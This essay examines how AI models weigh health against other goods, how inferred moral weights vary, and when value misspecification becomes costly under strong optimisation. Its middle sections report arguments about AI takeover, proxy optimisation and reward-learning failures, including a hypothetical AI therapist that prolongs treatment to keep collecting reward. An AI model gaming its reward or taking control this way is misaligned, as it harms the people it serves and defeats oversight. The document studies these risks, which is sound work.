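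When the prompt gave no weights for missed cases and false alarms, the models classified between 51% and 72% of the women who did not develop diabetes as high-risk. In effect, they treated missed cases as far worse than false alarms, by a margin that nobody had chosen. That might be sensible for a cheap follow-up test, but not for a treatment with serious side effects.

These models are older and much smaller than the leading ones in late 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning, so newer systems may do better. The experiment still suggests that, before relying on a weight in a prompt, a hospital could usefully change the number and check whether the decisions move in the right direction.

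### Learning weights from people

Developers can also train a model on human choices. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on decisions about kidney patients made by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and another ten for testing. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical method, reached 78% with the same data. Training moved the models towards human priorities but offered no advantage over fitting explicit weights or rules.

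When the data included coin flips, the trained models learned to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

People are an inconsistent source of training data. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same pair of life stories four weeks later, only 74% made the same choice. That rate is what we would expect if people answered at random 30% of the time and otherwise followed a stable preference. Half of the random answers would match the preference by chance, so even a perfect model of someone's preferences would predict only 85% of their answers. If decisions about kidneys are equally noisy, an accuracy of 77% is only 8 percentage points below the maximum.

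Random answers affect estimates of exchange rates less than they affect predictions of individual answers. If a fifth of people's answers are random, the measured effects of income and longevity both shrink by a fifth, so the ratio between them, which is the exchange rate, stays the same. Enough data can therefore recover the exchange rate, even though the random answers remain unpredictable.

Other kinds of instability are harder to correct. Boerstler and colleagues designed kidney scenarios to test whether people's moral preferences are stable, and collected answers over several sessions. Dickerson and colleagues, who reused the scenarios, describe people's preferences as unstable where important features conflict, and found that models and people also disagreed most in those cases. If someone puts age first one day and waiting time first the next, a weight fitted to their answers is a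 compromise they may never have endorsed. If researchers asked each question only once, they could not tell a change of mind from a disagreement between two people.

Averaging also hides lasting disagreement. After allowing for random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that, on average, 20% of people preferred the less popular life story. Giving GPT-5.4 details about a person, such as their age, family and attitudes to work and money, did not meaningfully improve its predictions. As with health-state values, the average may suit a public budget better than an individual patient.

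Mazeika and colleagues tried replacing a model's moral weights with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model simulated the citizens from profiles based on US census data. After a small Llama model was trained on the assembly's choices, its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. This shows that developers can change a model's choices, but the new weights represent the public only as well as the simulation does.

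### How large the errors are

To compare these errors with those in QALY estimates, it helps to express both as factors:

| Difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| A health-state value of 0.6 that should be 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Longevity against income, GPT-5.4's immediate answers and people's | 1.4 |
| Benefit of treating rheumatoid arthritis, US and UK value sets | 1.5 |
| Two typical deployment contexts, same model | 1.6 |
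| Most different questionnaires, same patients | 1.7 |
| Money against life, same model in five contexts | 1.9 |
| Longevity against income, GPT-5.4 after reasoning and people | 2.3 |
| Median pair of outcomes, same model in five contexts | 2.5 |
| Official British rates between money and health, excluding very rare diseases | 5.4 |
| Lives in Japan and the United States, GPT-4o with the original wording | 10 |

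The weights inferred from AI models usually vary by more than the error in a good estimate of a health-state value, and about as much as exchange rates between health and other goods, which governments and charities also commonly get wrong by a factor of two. If a system divides a budget between two equally important goods with diminishing returns, an error in the weight by a factor of 2.47 would waste about 9% of the money. If it chooses between whole programmes, the same error could lose up to 60% of the value the best programme would have produced.

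The ten-to-one rate for lives would be far worse, but it is the least trustworthy figure in the table because clearer wording greatly reduced the gaps. It is therefore poor evidence of a fixed bias, though it does show that some wordings can produce badly biased answers.

Official rates are easier to correct than the models' rates. The British government's £70,000 per QALY is the same in every document that uses it, so if that rate is wrong, an analyst can correct every result at once. If a model's weight depends on whether it is writing a news article or a school essay, no single correction will work.

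### Whether answers predict actions

All these experiments recorded what models wrote about described cases. None gave a model control over a real budget or a patient's treatment. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing whether the utilities also predict open-ended choices. They asked hypothetical questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the painting with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict many of the choices.

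Forcing a model to choose may distort its answers less than critics feared, at least in medicine. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to pick one option, about 99% of responses still recommended one. A model's stated reasons are a weaker guide than its choices to the weights it acts on. Responses in that study usually mentioned values on both sides of a dilemma, but the recommendation rarely changed between attempts.

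A model's broad rankings probably carry over from its answers to its actions. A model that consistently ranks saving a life above receiving money would be unlikely to reverse that order when managing a clinic. Exchange rates are much less likely to carry over, because they already differ between two writing tasks, and an agent's working instructions would change the context far more.

Researchers could test an agent's weights directly by putting it in charge of a simulated clinic or charity and telling it the outcomes of each programme. They could gradually increase the years of schooling that one programme provides until the agent switched to it, which would reveal the weight it was acting on. They would repeat the test with different instructions, budgets and kinds of work. If the agent always switched at about the same point, its owner could compare that weight with the intended one and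 correct the difference.

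## When strong optimisation makes errors costly

In most of the worked examples so far, a system chose between two or three options. A capable AI system could search millions, including many that no person would think of, and pursue whichever scored highest. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system optimising this strongly with even slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything worth having. If they are right, the limits on loss derived earlier would give little reassurance.

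### The claim that value is fragile

The best-known statement of this view is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He argues mainly by example. A powerful mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, would produce the feeling without discovering anything. Yudkowsky claims that more than one value is important enough that omitting it alone would ruin the future, but not that every value is.

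Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines the claim more broadly, as the idea that two slightly different sets of values may recommend very different futures once someone pursues each of them to the extreme. In another essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for this. A slightly wrong measure of value may track true value well among familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the measure may stop tracking true value. The option with the highest measured value could then be no better, on average, than one picked at random. This argument is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

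Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation breaks down. It may also prove too much. People's values differ slightly, so the same reasoning suggests that one person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to most other people, but Carlsmith expects many people's ideal futures to be much better than that.

The researcher Katja Grace also doubts the argument, because each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out an entire value, which is an unusual kind of small error. Someone describing a human face from scratch might forget the nostrils, but machine-learning systems trained on photographs generate convincing faces. A system that learned values from many examples might get them slightly wrong without missing any. One reply is that a strong optimiser would find and exploit any flaws in the learned values. Grace adds that the argument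 assumes an AI system will take control suddenly and keep its values for ever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence.

### More options and the factor rule

An ordinary error in a moral weight does limited damage even under strong optimisation. By the factor rule, a system whose exchange rates are wrong by at most a factor of *r* achieves at least 1/*r* of the best available value. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of options grows, because the proof involves only the chosen option and the best one.

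Having more options can make the outcome worse. Suppose the correct weight for a year of schooling is 0.25 QALYs, but a system uses 0.5. At first, its best option is a programme that yields 100 QALYs. It then finds a programme that yields 201 years of schooling, which is worth about 50 QALYs but scores 100.5. The system switches and loses about half the value. But it will always get at least half the value of the best option it has found. If it finds a programme worth 1,000 QALYs, for example, it will secure at least 500.

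A similar limit applies to errors measured in QALYs. If the system's score for every option is within *e* of the correct value, the loss is at most 2*e*, because the system can underrate the best option and overrate the chosen one by at most *e* each.

An AI whose values match people's in most cases can still choose the worst outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last one makes two trains crash. The AI has the same values for the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so it causes the crash. The paper also proves that, when the possible states form a continuum, no test of how often an AI's values roughly match people's can exclude every disaster. Some set of values will always pass the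 test and still give the highest score to the worst state.

A wrong weight cannot create an isolated error like this, because it changes every option's score in proportion to how much of that good the option contains. But the factor rule holds only if everything that matters has a weight, nothing worthless or harmful counts as good, and value really is a weighted sum. The most convincing examples of fragility violate at least one of these conditions.

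### Omitted goods

Leaving out a good makes its exchange rate with every other good wrong by an infinite factor, so the factor rule guarantees nothing. A system that gives schooling no weight would choose a programme that yields 1 QALY over one that yields 4,000 years of schooling, worth 1,000 QALYs.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a system that keeps optimising for only some of the goods people care about. Resources are limited, and having more of any good uses some of them up. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted good will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could cut an omitted good further and use the freed resources to increase an included one.

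Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but tell the system to maximise only the first two. True value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no good can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each included good and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Omitting half the goods loses 29% of the best value.

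The loss can be much greater if the omitted goods can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value can fall below any level if an omitted good can fall low enough and gains in the other goods cannot keep making up for its decline.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first result but criticises the second. The second result shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if the omitted goods could fall far enough, and sometimes they can't. Its conditions also exclude any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though omitting a good can do harm on those views too.

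Neth illustrates the first point with two goods, happiness and beauty. True value is their sum, neither can be negative, and limited resources require that:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total true value of 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each. In both cases, the result is about 2.4 below the best state.

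Neth therefore proposes a different condition. If some of an omitted good exists now, and any state with the least possible amount of it would be worse than the present, then fully optimising the incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than if the system had done nothing. The condition seems to fit a system that controls a national budget and counts only QALYs, because closing every school would probably be worse than the status quo, however many hospitals the money paid for. It fits less well if the system controls only a small health fund, since that money would never have gone to schools.

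These results describe the end state of optimisation but don't show how quickly a system would reach it. They also assume that cutting an omitted good always frees resources, which is sometimes false. A system that maximised QALYs would still need schools to train nurses, and would probably keep teaching most children to read. It would cut the parts of education that do nothing for health.

### Adding goods that should multiply

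An AI can take every good into account and still fail badly if it combines them in the wrong way. Suppose people need both of two goods, *a* and *b*. Health and liberty might be like this, if perfect health is worth little to someone in solitary confinement. Let true value be the square root of *a* × *b*, which is zero if either good is missing. The AI instead maximises *a* + *b*. It has a budget of 1, and each unit of spending buys 1.05 units of *a* or 1 unit of *b*.

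Every pound moved from *b* to *a* raises the AI's score slightly, so it spends everything on *a*:

| Share spent on *a* | AI's score, *a* + *b* | True value, √(*ab*) | Correct value of one unit of *a*, in units of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.025 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 1.038 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 1.045 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 1.050 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1.050 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's score rises by only 2.4%, while true value falls from about 0.51 to zero. The AI treats a unit of *a* as worth one unit of *b*, which is almost right at an even split, where the correct figure is 0.95. Someone who checked the weights against current spending would find an error of 5%. But as *b* becomes scarce, the correct exchange rate moves further from the one the AI uses. The factor rule doesn't help here because no single factor limits the error across all the options.

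The loss depends heavily on the strength of the optimisation. A system that could move only 5% of the budget away from an even split would lose 0.5% of the value, while one with full control of the budget would lose all of it. This is the clearest support for the claim that value is fragile, and it does not depend on exotic technology. A spreadsheet that adds goods in fixed proportions would recommend the same spending, though the people reading it would probably notice that *b* received no money.

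### Rewarding means as ends

People often approve of a step because of what it leads to. An AI system trained on their approval may come to value the step for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce the worst possible result.

Their example has three states. An agent usually waits in a common state, which is worth 0 per step. At each step it has a small chance, ε, of moving to an intermediate state, which costs 1. From there it can go on to the goal, which is worth a large amount *M*, and afterwards it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes and pay 1 at every step. The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average per step of:

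ε(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

If *M* is 100 and ε is 1%, the average is 0.97. Suppose the agent's trainers are pleased whenever it reaches the intermediate state, because they expect the goal to follow. The agent then learns to value that state at +1 instead of −1, an error of 2 on a scale of about 100. With the learned values, always moving on scores 0.99 per step and staying in the intermediate state scores 1, so the agent stays there forever. The true average is then −1, the lowest possible.

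The general theorem covers learned values that mix each state's true reward with the future reward a person would expect from it. However small the share of expected reward, the agent will get stuck if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Marklund and colleagues proved this only for the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are rare and it is easy to repeat a state that is bad in itself but promising.

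Their medical example is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value the early successes could keep repeating the one-minute exercise, because a cured patient would stop coming and earn it no further reward. A game-playing agent has already done something similar. It had learned from human feedback to value climbing a ladder towards a key, and it stayed at the top without fetching the key.

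This error does so much harm because it can be repeated. An analyst who counts both a year of schooling's effect on income and the income itself counts the same benefit twice, which at most doubles its weight. But a hospital system that earns credit for every follow-up appointment can keep collecting that credit without making anyone healthier. The designers would probably notice an endless series of appointments and fix the problem, but they might miss a subtler version.

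### Trading off every good at the wrong rate

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues also ask whether disaster is possible when a system's objective includes all the right goods and always ranks more of each as better. They call such an objective a "tradeoff proxy", because it can differ from people's values only in how it trades one good against another.

The answer depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one good without reducing another. If the possible amounts of every good are limited, the theorem states that some trade-off proxy leads to a state people value at η or less exactly when the frontier contains such a state. For any point on the frontier, there is a set of values that rises with every good and is highest at that point. In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction.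 Some set of values that includes both goods would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The theorem shows that bad trade-off proxies exist, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this risk would require knowing how probable each set of values is. They note that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the learning system.

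A proxy may also need very large errors to reach the worst points on the frontier. To illustrate how trade-offs can go wrong, the paper supposes that people value 2*a* + *b* while the system maximises *a* + 2*b*. For people, a unit of *a* is worth two units of *b*, but for the system it is worth half a unit, so the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of four. If neither good can be negative, the factor rule guarantees at least 25% of the best value. The actual result depends on which combinations are possible:

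| Possible combinations | State the system chooses | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1 (a quarter circle) | *a* = 0.45, *b* = 0.89 | 80% |
| *a* + *b* ≤ 1 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 50% |
| *a* + 1.96*b* ≤ 1 | *a* = 0, *b* = 0.51 | 26% |

When value is a weighted sum, losing 99% of it would take an error of at least a hundredfold in the relative weights. The theorem covers proxies with errors that large, and also proxies whose exchange rates vary with the amount of each good, as in the example of *a* × *b*. Neither kind is what people usually mean by slightly wrong values.

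Reaching the worst possible state requires even more unusual conditions. That state would have to lie on the frontier, and no other possible state could have less of one good than it does without having more of another. These conditions can't hold if the system can leave its budget unspent, because spending nothing provides less of everything. The outcome could still be almost as bad as spending nothing.

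### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even good futures may fall far short of the best one. In their view, most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half the value humanity could achieve. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

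One reason errors can be costly is that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If five independent factors are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. Modest shortfalls also compound, since ten factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35.

However, a shortfall in a factor is different from an error in its weight. Suppose a system correctly treats value as a product but gives the factors the wrong weights. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the earlier model of a budget with logarithmic returns applies. In that model, a twofold error in the exchange rate between two equally important goods wasted less than 6% of the budget. The product structure is dangerous mainly when a system adds the factors or leaves one out.

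Scale is another reason errors can matter so much. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if value is proportional to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. Other views set an upper limit on how much good things can add and a separate limit on how much bad things can subtract. Suppose the two limits are the same size, and that one flourishing star system gets halfway to the first while one equally bad system gets halfway to the second. If people settled all 10²² reachable stars and one system was as bad as the others were good, the future would lose at least half its value.

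At the scale of the universe, one part in 10²² is an entire star system of misery. Most of the mistakes that Forethought lists are similarly large. Future societies might treat conscious digital beings as property, which could give the welfare of most of the population no weight. They might fill the universe with blissful experiences but neglect autonomy, or prioritise autonomy over bliss when only experience matters. Each of these mistakes leaves out a good entirely rather than giving it a slightly wrong weight.

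The discount rate is an exception, because the effect of a small error in it grows with time. Choosing 1.5% rather than 3.5% a year changes the weight of a benefit 50 years away less than threefold, but that of a benefit 500 years away by a factor of about 17,000. The same error would therefore matter far more in a system that planned for centuries than in a government spreadsheet.

How much an error matters also depends on how much is at stake. A clinic that achieves half of the best possible benefit still does useful work. But if a single system controlled the whole future, losing half of the future's value would be as bad as a 50% risk of extinction, as Wei Dai argued against Armstrong. The factor rule allows losses of that size when exchange rates are wrong by a factor of two, which is common.

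However, people can reach a narrow target by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Similarly, people or AI systems that aim at what is best and can correct their mistakes may reach it, even though they would almost never do so by chance.

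### Choosing among many noisy estimates

Strong optimisation can cause problems even when all the weights are right, because the estimates of what each programme achieves contain random errors. The programme with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose benefits were overestimated, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

Suppose 100 programmes would each gain exactly 100 QALYs, and the estimates of these gains each have a standard error of 10. The highest estimate will be about 125 on average. With a million programmes, it will be about 149. The programme with the highest estimate will gain fewer QALYs than expected, but choosing it loses no QALYs, because every other programme would also have gained 100.

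A system that takes estimates at face value can lose QALYs when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the true values of 100 new programmes vary around 100 QALYs with a standard deviation of 10, and their estimates have a standard error of 20. A well-studied programme is known to gain 115 QALYs. The highest estimate among the new programmes will be about 156, so the system will choose that programme. On average, its true value will be only about 111, which is 4 QALYs less than the well-studied one.

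The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the expected true value is:

100 + (estimate − 100) × 10² / (10² + 20²)

The fraction is 0.2, so an estimate of 156 becomes 111, and the system correctly chooses the well-studied programme.

Searching more widely by itself still improves the choice, even though it widens the gap between the chosen programme's estimated and true values. Among a million new programmes of this kind, the highest estimate would be about 209 and that programme's true value about 122, which is higher than that of the well-studied programme.

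The result changes if a few estimates are wildly wrong. Suppose one estimate in a thousand contains a mistake that adds anything up to a million QALYs. A search of 100 programmes has about a 10% chance of including such a mistake. A search of a million will include about a thousand, and the winner will almost certainly be the programme with the largest mistake. Its true value will be about 100 QALYs on average, no better than a random choice. This is a small-scale example of extremal Goodhart, and it shows that the argument depends on errors that can be far larger than the real differences between options.

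Errors in weights have a different effect, because a wrong weight affects all programmes that provide the same good. It makes the system favour programmes that provide a lot of the overvalued good, but the factor rule limits the resulting loss. A few absurd estimates may therefore be more dangerous than a moderately wrong exchange rate for a system that searches very widely.

### The same error in every copy

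Many copies of one AI system may make the same kind of decision in different places. Neth argues that a flawed objective matters much more in an AI system deployed across the planet than in a single person. The system would do more harm, but it would also make more decisions. A fairer comparison is between the system and separate advisers who together make as many decisions but each make their own mistakes.

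Suppose 10,000 towns each face the earlier choice between option A and option B, which includes the schooling. A town that wrongly chooses A loses 25 QALYs. If each town has its own adviser, and each adviser independently has a one-in-four chance of undervaluing schooling enough to choose A, about 2,500 towns will choose wrongly and lose about 62,500 QALYs in total.

If every town uses a copy of the same AI, and that AI has a one-in-four chance of making the same error, the towns will either all choose correctly and lose nothing or all choose wrongly and lose 250,000 QALYs in total. The expected loss is still 62,500 QALYs, so sharing an AI makes the loss more variable but no larger on average.

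The loss also falls on the same people each time. Suppose a child's education depends on four such decisions in a row. The chance that all four wrongly go against schooling is 1 in 256 with separate advisers and 1 in 4 with copies of one AI. If losing four years of school is more than four times as bad as losing one, the expected loss does rise, because the shared error concentrates the harm. The expected loss can also rise if all the copies send money to the same charity, which may run out of good ways to use it.

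The US lung score had this problem in 2023. Every transplant centre used the same points, so patients with blood type O could not escape the error by joining another centre's waiting list. But a single correction fixed the score everywhere within seven months. Correcting thousands of advisers, each with a different bias, would have been much harder.

Decisions made by copies of a language model may share fewer errors than decisions based on a published score. Trhlik and colleagues found that one model's exchange rates can change with the task, so copies with different instructions may make different mistakes. This would spread the harm more widely but also make the errors harder to find and correct.

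## Ways to choose when weights are uncertain

An AI system's owner can rarely wait until everyone agrees on the correct moral weights. The owner can instead choose using one of several methods that don't require this agreement. These methods have different requirements, and each can fail.

### Varying the weights

The simplest test is to change one weight at a time and check whether the choice changes. It needs only a plausible range for each weight but, as the earlier example with income showed, it can miss errors that combine. In that example, option A yields 300 QALYs, and option B yields 100 QALYs, 500 years of schooling and a year of doubled income for each of 250 people. The best guesses are 0.25 QALYs for a year of schooling and 0.4 for a year of doubled income, so B is ahead with the equivalent of 325 QALYs. Suppose each weight could be up to 40% too high or too low, with every value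 in between equally likely.

A simulation can vary both weights at once. The computer draws a value for each weight, scores both options, and records which one wins and how much the owner loses by choosing B. After thousands of draws, the analyst can report how often each option wins and the average loss:

| Weights that vary | How often A wins | Average loss from choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling only | 25% | 3.1 QALYs |
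| Income only | 19% | 1.4 QALYs |
| Both, independently | 26% | 5.7 QALYs |
| Both, always in the same direction | 36% | 11.7 QALYs |
| Both, always in opposite directions | 0% | 0 |

Testing one weight at a time suggests an average loss of about 3 QALYs at most. If the two errors always go in the same direction, the average loss is almost four times as large. Even a simulation understates this loss by half if it draws the two weights independently.

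Errors in the weights for schooling and income are likely to be correlated if the analyst values schooling by the income it brings. If the rate for converting income into QALYs undervalues income, both weights will be too low by the same proportion. The analyst should then draw the conversion rate once and use it for both weights.

Facts can interact in the same way. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 planning tasks in which the agents had to ask a person for missing facts. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that had none of the other missing facts. For an agent that had all the others, lacking the limit could make even the safest plan 14% worse than the best one. The opposite was true of one vehicle's early return time. Lacking it could lead to a 35% loss for an agent with none of the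 other facts, but a loss of under 1% for an agent with all of them.

A simulation's reliability depends on the ranges chosen for its weights, and it cannot vary the weight of a good it omits. An analyst who suspects an omission can add the good with a wide range of weights, starting at zero, and see how often the choice changes.

### Three rules for choosing

In the original schooling example, A yields 300 QALYs and B yields 200 QALYs and 500 years of schooling. If the correct weight for a year of schooling is anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, B is worth between 275 and 375 QALYs. Three common rules disagree about what to do:

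| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 300 | 325 | B |
| Minimax regret (smallest worst loss) | 75 | 25 | B |
| Maximin (best worst outcome) | 300 | 275 | A |

Expected value takes account of how likely each weight is. If the owner's probabilities are right, no other rule does better on average. But the owner has to supply those probabilities, and the choice can depend on them. If the owner thought low weights were more likely and the average weight was 0.18, B would be worth only 290 QALYs and the rule would pick A.

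Minimax regret requires only the range of the weight, so it suits an owner who can defend the limits of 0.15 and 0.35 but not any particular probabilities between them. With two options and one uncertain weight, it picks whichever option is better at the middle of the range, so a careless choice of limits can change the result. For example, reducing the lower limit to 0.05 would raise B's worst loss to 75 and make the options tie.

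Minimax regret can also change its ranking of A and B when a third option is added. Suppose option C turns a school into a clinic, which gains 420 QALYs but loses 400 years of schooling. C is worth 360 QALYs at the lowest weight and 280 at the highest. The worst loss is now 75 for A, 85 for B and 95 for C, so the rule picks A, even though A and B are unchanged and C is rejected.

Maximin selects A because A guarantees 300 QALYs and B doesn't. The rule is attractive when falling below some level would be intolerable. Its main drawback is that only the worst case counts, so it would still select A if B could be worth 10,000 QALYs.

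A's guarantee also depends on the unit of measurement. If we count in years of schooling instead, A is worth between 857 and 2,000 years and B between 1,071 and 1,833. B has the better worst case, so maximin picks B. A looked safe only because we measured in QALYs, which made the value of 300 QALYs certain by definition. Maximin therefore makes more sense for uncertain facts, such as how many patients will survive, than for uncertain exchange rates. Minimax regret picks B in either unit in this example.

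AI developers can build similar caution into training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains systems against a set of plausible reward functions instead of just one. As with minimax regret, this protects only against errors within the set.

### When to ask people

A system can refer the question to people instead of choosing by itself. This is worthwhile when the expected gain from better weights exceeds what is lost by asking. In the schooling example, the expected value of perfect information was 3.1 QALYs. At NICE's threshold of £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, learning the correct weight would be worth about £78,000–£109,000, which would pay for several committee meetings. But if waiting for the committee lost 1% of B's benefit, the loss would be 3.25 QALYs, which is more than the 3.1 QALYs expected from learning the weight.

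The value of asking depends on the question. Suppose the system asks whether a year of schooling is worth more than 0.25 QALYs. If the answer is yes, it should fund B. If no, the weight is between 0.15 and 0.25, with an average of 0.20, which is the switching value, so the two options tie. Neither answer gives the system a reason to switch to A, so the question is worthless. Asking whether the weight is above 0.20 would be worth the full 3.1 QALYs.

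The answer must also be reliable. Switching to A gains an average of 12.5 QALYs if the weight is below 0.20 and loses an average of 37.5 if it is above 0.20, which is three times as likely. Weighted by probability, the potential loss is nine times the potential gain, so the system should switch only if the people it asks are right more than 90% of the time. The required accuracy is probably lower, because people are most likely to be wrong when the weight is close to 0.20 and a mistake does little harm.

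*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a method for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible user preference is, simulates answers to several questions, and calculates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's value exceeds that penalty. The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight bookings and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand.

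One alternative was for the system to ask whenever its confidence fell below a set level, but this rule ignores the stakes. In the schooling example, a system would be only 75% confident in B, but a wrong choice would lose at most 25 QALYs. If a wrong choice could lose 100,000 QALYs, a system might need to ask even when it was 99% confident.

Current models are not very good at choosing the right questions to ask. Tang and colleagues tested four leading models and included irrelevant facts that sounded as important as the relevant ones. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, compared with 32–41% of those that didn't. Since models also rarely express indecision about moral dilemmas, an owner should probably set the conditions under which a model asks questions instead of leaving them to the model.

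People's time is limited, so a system should search for answers before asking them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing requirement before interrupting a person. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the fee for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60. A search could find the exchange rate between quality-adjusted life years and other goods in an official rulebook, but it couldn't settle whether the rulebook is right.

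Asking about the weight is usually more efficient than asking about each decision. A committee that reviewed 10,000 similar choices would have little time for each one, whereas one careful answer about the value of schooling could improve them all.

### Giving several moral views a say

People may still disagree after careful discussion. For such cases, Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea of a moral parliament, an imaginary body in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the chooser thinks it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer a minority concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the chooser never ends up with one that hardly anybody supported.

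The parliament avoids some problems with simpler methods, such as following the single most likely view. Suppose someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally between ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism. Egoism is then the most likely single view, so this method would require the person to act selfishly.

Another method is to multiply each view's score for an option by the probability of that view and add up the results. This total is called expected choiceworthiness. The method requires a common scale for views that may have nothing in common, and an improbable view can dominate the total if the stakes are enormous under that view. In the parliament, higher stakes don't give a view more delegates.

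Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a moral parliament for health budgets. Clatterbuck (2025), in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, describes six moral views that it can represent, including utilitarian and libertarian ones. Each view has numerical weights for factors such as the beneficiaries' age, while experts separately judge what each project would achieve. In the "Rule of Rescue" view, saving lives has a weight of 1 and improving them has a weight of 0.1, whereas both have a weight of 1 in the utilitarian view.

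Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, gave the six views equal representation and asked the parliament to divide a COVID-19 budget among five projects. The result depended heavily on the voting method:

| Method | Allocation |
|---|---|
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | Everything to vaccine research |
| Maximin (best result for the least satisfied view) | A fairly even split |
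| Approval voting | Vaccine research and vaccine outreach |
| Borda voting (points for each rank) | Vaccine outreach |
| Each view spends a sixth of the budget | A varied mix, with nothing for mask mandates |

Under expected choiceworthiness, all the money went to research because two views strongly favoured it. When Clatterbuck assumed diminishing returns, the same method allocated only a slight majority to vaccine projects.

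These allocations are demonstrations rather than advice, because the researchers invented the six participants and assumed that every project does the same total amount of good. The tool adds up the different considerations, so enough benefits could outweigh a rights violation. It can't represent a view that forbids such violations absolutely, although the researchers think a later version could.

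Which views are included can matter as much as the voting method. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which language models play the members of an ethics committee. Two panels of six, with four members in common, debated how to ration ventilators. Both voted 4–2 to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a weighted lottery, but three of the four shared members changed their votes between panels. The simulated nurse, for instance, stopped supporting the withdrawal of ventilators after a legal adviser on the second panel raised the legal risks. The models also cited studies that don't exist and got some QALY figures wrong, so someone needs to check the facts in such debates.

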